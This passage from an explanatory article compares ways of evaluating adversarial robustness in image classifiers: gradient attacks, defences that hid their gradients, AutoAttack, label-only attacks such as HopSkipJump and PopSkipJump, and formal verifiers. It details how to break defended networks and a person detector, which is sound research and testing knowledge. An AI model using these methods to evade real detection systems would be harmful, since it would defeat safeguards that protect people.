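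Some gaps were much larger than the averages. In many cases, the smallest flip was 30% or 40% smaller than the best one the attack had found. For one image of a 9, the proven flips were 21% to 47% smaller. In the worst cases, the gradient at the original image pointed away from the nearest flip. A small step towards the proven flip was enough to correct gradient descent's path, but small random steps didn't help much. Random starts therefore help less here than in the one-input network.

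On the 35 tasks that the solver finished for both networks with L-infinity, adversarial training raised the average smallest flip distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. A gradient attack alone couldn't have shown this, because larger distances might only mean that adversarial training had made the attack worse at finding small changes.

The verifiers in recent competitions handle far larger networks than these, so researchers could now repeat the comparison on a more realistic scale.

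### Defences that hid their gradients

Several defences have made the gradient useless without removing the small input changes that flip the classifier's answer. An early example was defensive distillation, which trains a network with its raw scores divided by a constant, often 100, and then runs it without the division. The network learns to produce much larger scores to compensate. Carlini and Wagner found that the total size of these scores averaged 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it.

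Multiplying a network's raw scores by a large positive constant doesn't change the label, but it can reduce the gradient of the usual loss to zero. With two labels, a lead of z in raw score gives a final score of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the gradient is proportional to one minus that score. A lead of 1 gives a final score of 0.73, so the factor is 0.27. Multiplying the raw scores by 100 raises the lead to 100, and 32-bit arithmetic then rounds the final score to exactly 1, which makes the gradient zero. Dividing the raw scores by 100 before computing the loss restores the gradient.

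Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, relied on hidden gradients. The designers of all nine had claimed that their defences could withstand an attacker with full access. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, without allowing larger input changes than the original tests had.

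Attacks needed a different method for each way of hiding the gradient. Some defences pass the picture through a step with no usable slope, such as rounding. The attack runs this step normally in the forward pass, then computes the gradient as if the step left the picture unchanged. Other defences alter the picture or network at random, so the attack averages the gradient over many random draws. Others put the picture through a long optimization, which makes the gradient vanish or explode, so the attack searches over a different set of variables that bypasses the optimization.

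Training on one-step adversarial examples can also mislead a tester. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network on such examples, its error rate on them fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that training on one-step examples with a large radius gave no robustness to PGD. The network had learned to handle the narrow set of images that one step produces.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a gradient search has missed input changes that would flip the classifier's answer. One-step attacks may succeed more often than attacks with many steps, or black-box attacks more often than those with full access to the classifier. With no limit on the size of the change, an attack should always succeed, so a success rate below 100% means the search is at fault.

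Random sampling can also test the gradients, which are misleading if 100,000 or more random draws include a flip where the gradient search found none. In the one-input network at x = −0.1, one draw in ten would reveal the problem. In a large image, random draws usually miss close flips, so finding none doesn't show that the gradients are reliable.

### AutoAttack and current practice

Testers had often overestimated robustness simply by choosing poor settings for PGD. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore combined four attacks whose settings never change. Their program, AutoAttack, counts an image as flipped if any of these succeeds:

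- Auto-PGD with the usual loss, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong labels.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest flip, for 100 steps towards each of the nine labels.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and uses only the classifier's scores, for 5,000 queries.

The total is about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries per image. Auto-PGD chooses its own step size, starting at twice the radius. It halves the step when fewer than 75% of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best result has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best point so far.

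The scale-free loss addresses the problem that distillation exposed by dividing the correct label's lead over the next label by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks with published defences. In all but one case, it found a lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. In the exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 starts of 200 steps each.

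No single attack would have been enough. On one network for CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy was 79.67% under Auto-PGD with the usual loss but 40.22% under all four attacks together. On another, FAB found no flips, but Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. Square Attack lowered accuracy slightly more than any of the three gradient attacks even on a released version of Mądry and colleagues' digit network, which doesn't seem to mask its gradients.

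AutoAttack has since become a common test of robustness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard with more than 120 defended networks. It lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy found by any known attack. When the second figure is lower, another attack has found flips that AutoAttack missed.

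*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still calls AutoAttack a popular benchmark and runs it on 1,024 images at several radii. It also cites a 2019 checklist by Nicholas Carlini and others, who advise testers to use varied attacks, check that each has converged, and design attacks for the particular defence. AutoAttack does the first two well, but it is a fixed program and can't adapt to a new defence. Its developers, Croce and Hein, offer it as a minimum test.

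### Trees and hand-built detectors

Some classifiers have no useful gradient even though nobody tried to hide it. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a pixel is brighter than 0.5, and its output stays constant until an input value crosses a threshold. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, even when many trees are combined by voting.

Suppose three one-question trees vote on the four-pixel picture (0.20, 0.50, 0.50, 0.80). The first tree votes "person" if the first pixel is above 0.195, the second if the second pixel is below 0.515, and the third if the third pixel is above 0.49. All three vote "person", so two must change to flip the answer. The slope is zero both at the original picture and at random starting points, so PGD can't move from any of them. A solver can treat each threshold as an "or" and compare the combinations. The smallest change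 that flips the answer darkens the first pixel by 0.005 and the third by 0.01. With hundreds of deep trees, the number of combinations grows quickly, much as it does with ReLU units.

OpenCV's human detector is a less clear-cut case because much of its arithmetic, which measures edges and adds them up, has usable gradients. But a tester who sees only whether the detector found a person gets the same answer after nearly every tiny change, so estimating gradients one pixel at a time would give almost all zeros. At MAYA's rate of five pictures per second, it would also take more than eight hours to run the 150,529 queries needed for a 224 by 224 colour picture. A tester with the source code could instead compute the gradients directly, replacing steps that lack usable gradients with smooth ones, as Athalye and colleagues did.

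Neither the 2016 study of the detector nor the 2017 paper on MAYA reports a direct comparison with a gradient method. The MAYA paper compared it with single-pixel changes and random matrices. The closest comparison is on ImageNet photographs, where MAYA took between 6 and 72 minutes per picture and DeepFool took about half a second on CaffeNet. The computers and pictures differed, and DeepFool had the network's weights, while MAYA used only the network's outputs. The gap is still large enough to suggest that a tester with the weights of an ordinary neural network should try a gradient method first.

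### Searching with labels alone

MAYA competes more closely with attacks that don't need the classifier's weights. One such attack generates adversarial examples on a substitute network, but it finds fewer flips than a direct attack. Mądry and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of images correctly under a direct PGD attack and 64.2% when the adversarial examples came from a separately trained copy.

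HopSkipJump works on the target itself and needs only its final label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, report that it takes far fewer queries than several earlier label-only attacks. As *Back in Black* (2021) explains, it begins by adding random noise to the picture until the label changes. It then repeats three steps:

1. It searches the line between the altered picture and the original, halving the gap each time, until it reaches the boundary.
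2. It makes many small random changes at the boundary, adds up those that give the wrong label and subtracts the rest. The result points roughly along the gradient.
3. It takes a step in that direction, further into the region with the wrong label, and returns to the first step.

This method can get past a flat stretch. For the one-input network at x = −0.1, suppose the noise first produces x = 0.6, which has label B. The search then tries 0.25 (A), 0.425 (B), 0.3375 (B) and 0.294 (A), converging on 0.3, where the label changes.

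The second step is where large pictures become expensive. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, give a formula for the expected cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients, where 1 means perfect agreement. For n random changes centred on a sharp boundary, with d numbers in the picture, it becomes

cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + π(d − 1)/(2n))

With 1,000 queries, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.67 for a 784-pixel digit image but only 0.065 for the 224 by 224 colour image. Reaching 0.67 on the colour image would take about 190,000 queries per estimate.

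HopSkipJump also assumes that the same picture always gets the same label. Some defences add randomness on purpose, and a faulty connection or a human judge can have a similar effect. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues replaced a small share of a digit classifier's answers with random wrong ones and measured the median size of the flips:

| Random answers | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of 3 answers | PopSkipJump |
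|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Wrong answers do the most damage in the halving search. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, ten answers are all correct only 60% of the time, and one early mistake can ruin the search. In the example above, a wrong B at 0.25 would send the search to the range between −0.1 and 0.25, which contains no flip. Wrong answers affect the gradient estimate much less because they mostly average out. At a 5% error rate, the estimate needs only about 23% more random changes for the same accuracy.

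PopSkipJump replaces HopSkipJump's binary search with one that tracks the probability of each possible boundary position. It chooses each query to reveal as much as possible about the position and the noise, then calculates how many random changes the gradient estimate needs. At 5% noise, repeating every query three times took 2.35 times as many queries as PopSkipJump and produced slightly larger input changes. PopSkipJump did as well against several randomized defences as HopSkipJump did against the same networks without them, so the randomness added almost no protection against this kind of attack.

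Random answers would also cause a search that stops at the first flip, as MAYA does, to report false flips. If 5% of answers were wrong, the search would stop after about 20 tries on average, even if no picture in the neighbourhood had a different label. Running the detector several times on each reported flip would catch most of these errors.

### What a failed search means

*Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) separates two kinds of evidence about a defence. The best attack found so far gives an upper bound on robustness, because a stronger attack may exist, while a proof gives a lower bound that no attack can beat. For one picture, a flip at distance 0.042 shows that the smallest flip distance is at most 0.042, and a solver run that completes at radius 0.037 without finding a flip shows that it is more than 0.037.

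| Method | Access needed | Cost per picture | Size of flip found | If it finds no flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint solver | Formula and weights | Seconds to days, with possible timeouts | Smallest, to a chosen precision | A completed run proves that none exists within the radius |
| Statistical test | Labels | 1,146 queries with MAYA's settings | Usually far from the smallest | The flip probability is below a bound, with a stated risk of error |
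| Gradient-based search | Weights | 1 to 200,000 gradients per start | Often close to the smallest | Proves nothing |
| Label-only search | Labels | Many queries, rising with picture size | Can be small, given enough queries | Proves nothing |

Treating each random start of a gradient search as one sample in a statistical test gives only a weak bound on the success rate. After five failed starts, a tester can say with 95% confidence that a random start succeeds less than 45% of the time. In the one-input network, where the true success rate is 40%, a tester could see five failures and correctly conclude this even though changing the input by 0.4 flips the answer.

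### Why verifiers attack first

Current verifiers usually try a gradient attack first and start their slower calculations only if it fails. If the attack takes 1 second and the solver takes 100, this order saves time on average whenever the attack succeeds on more than 1% of tasks. In the 2026 verification competition, 37% of the tasks that α,β-CROWN solved had a flip, and the basic entry SuperSimple found 85% as many flips with a gradient search alone. At similar rates, the attack would settle nearly a third of the tasks and cut the average time from 100 seconds to about 70.

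A flip found by an attack also reduces the number of calls a solver needs to find the smallest flip. Carlini and colleagues gave Reluplex the attack's result as a starting point because each call to the solver took a lot of computation. They then repeatedly halved the range of possible distances until it was narrower than 0.001. This takes about 6 calls when the attack has found an L-infinity flip at a distance of 0.042, compared with 10 when the range extends up to 1, the largest possible change to a pixel.
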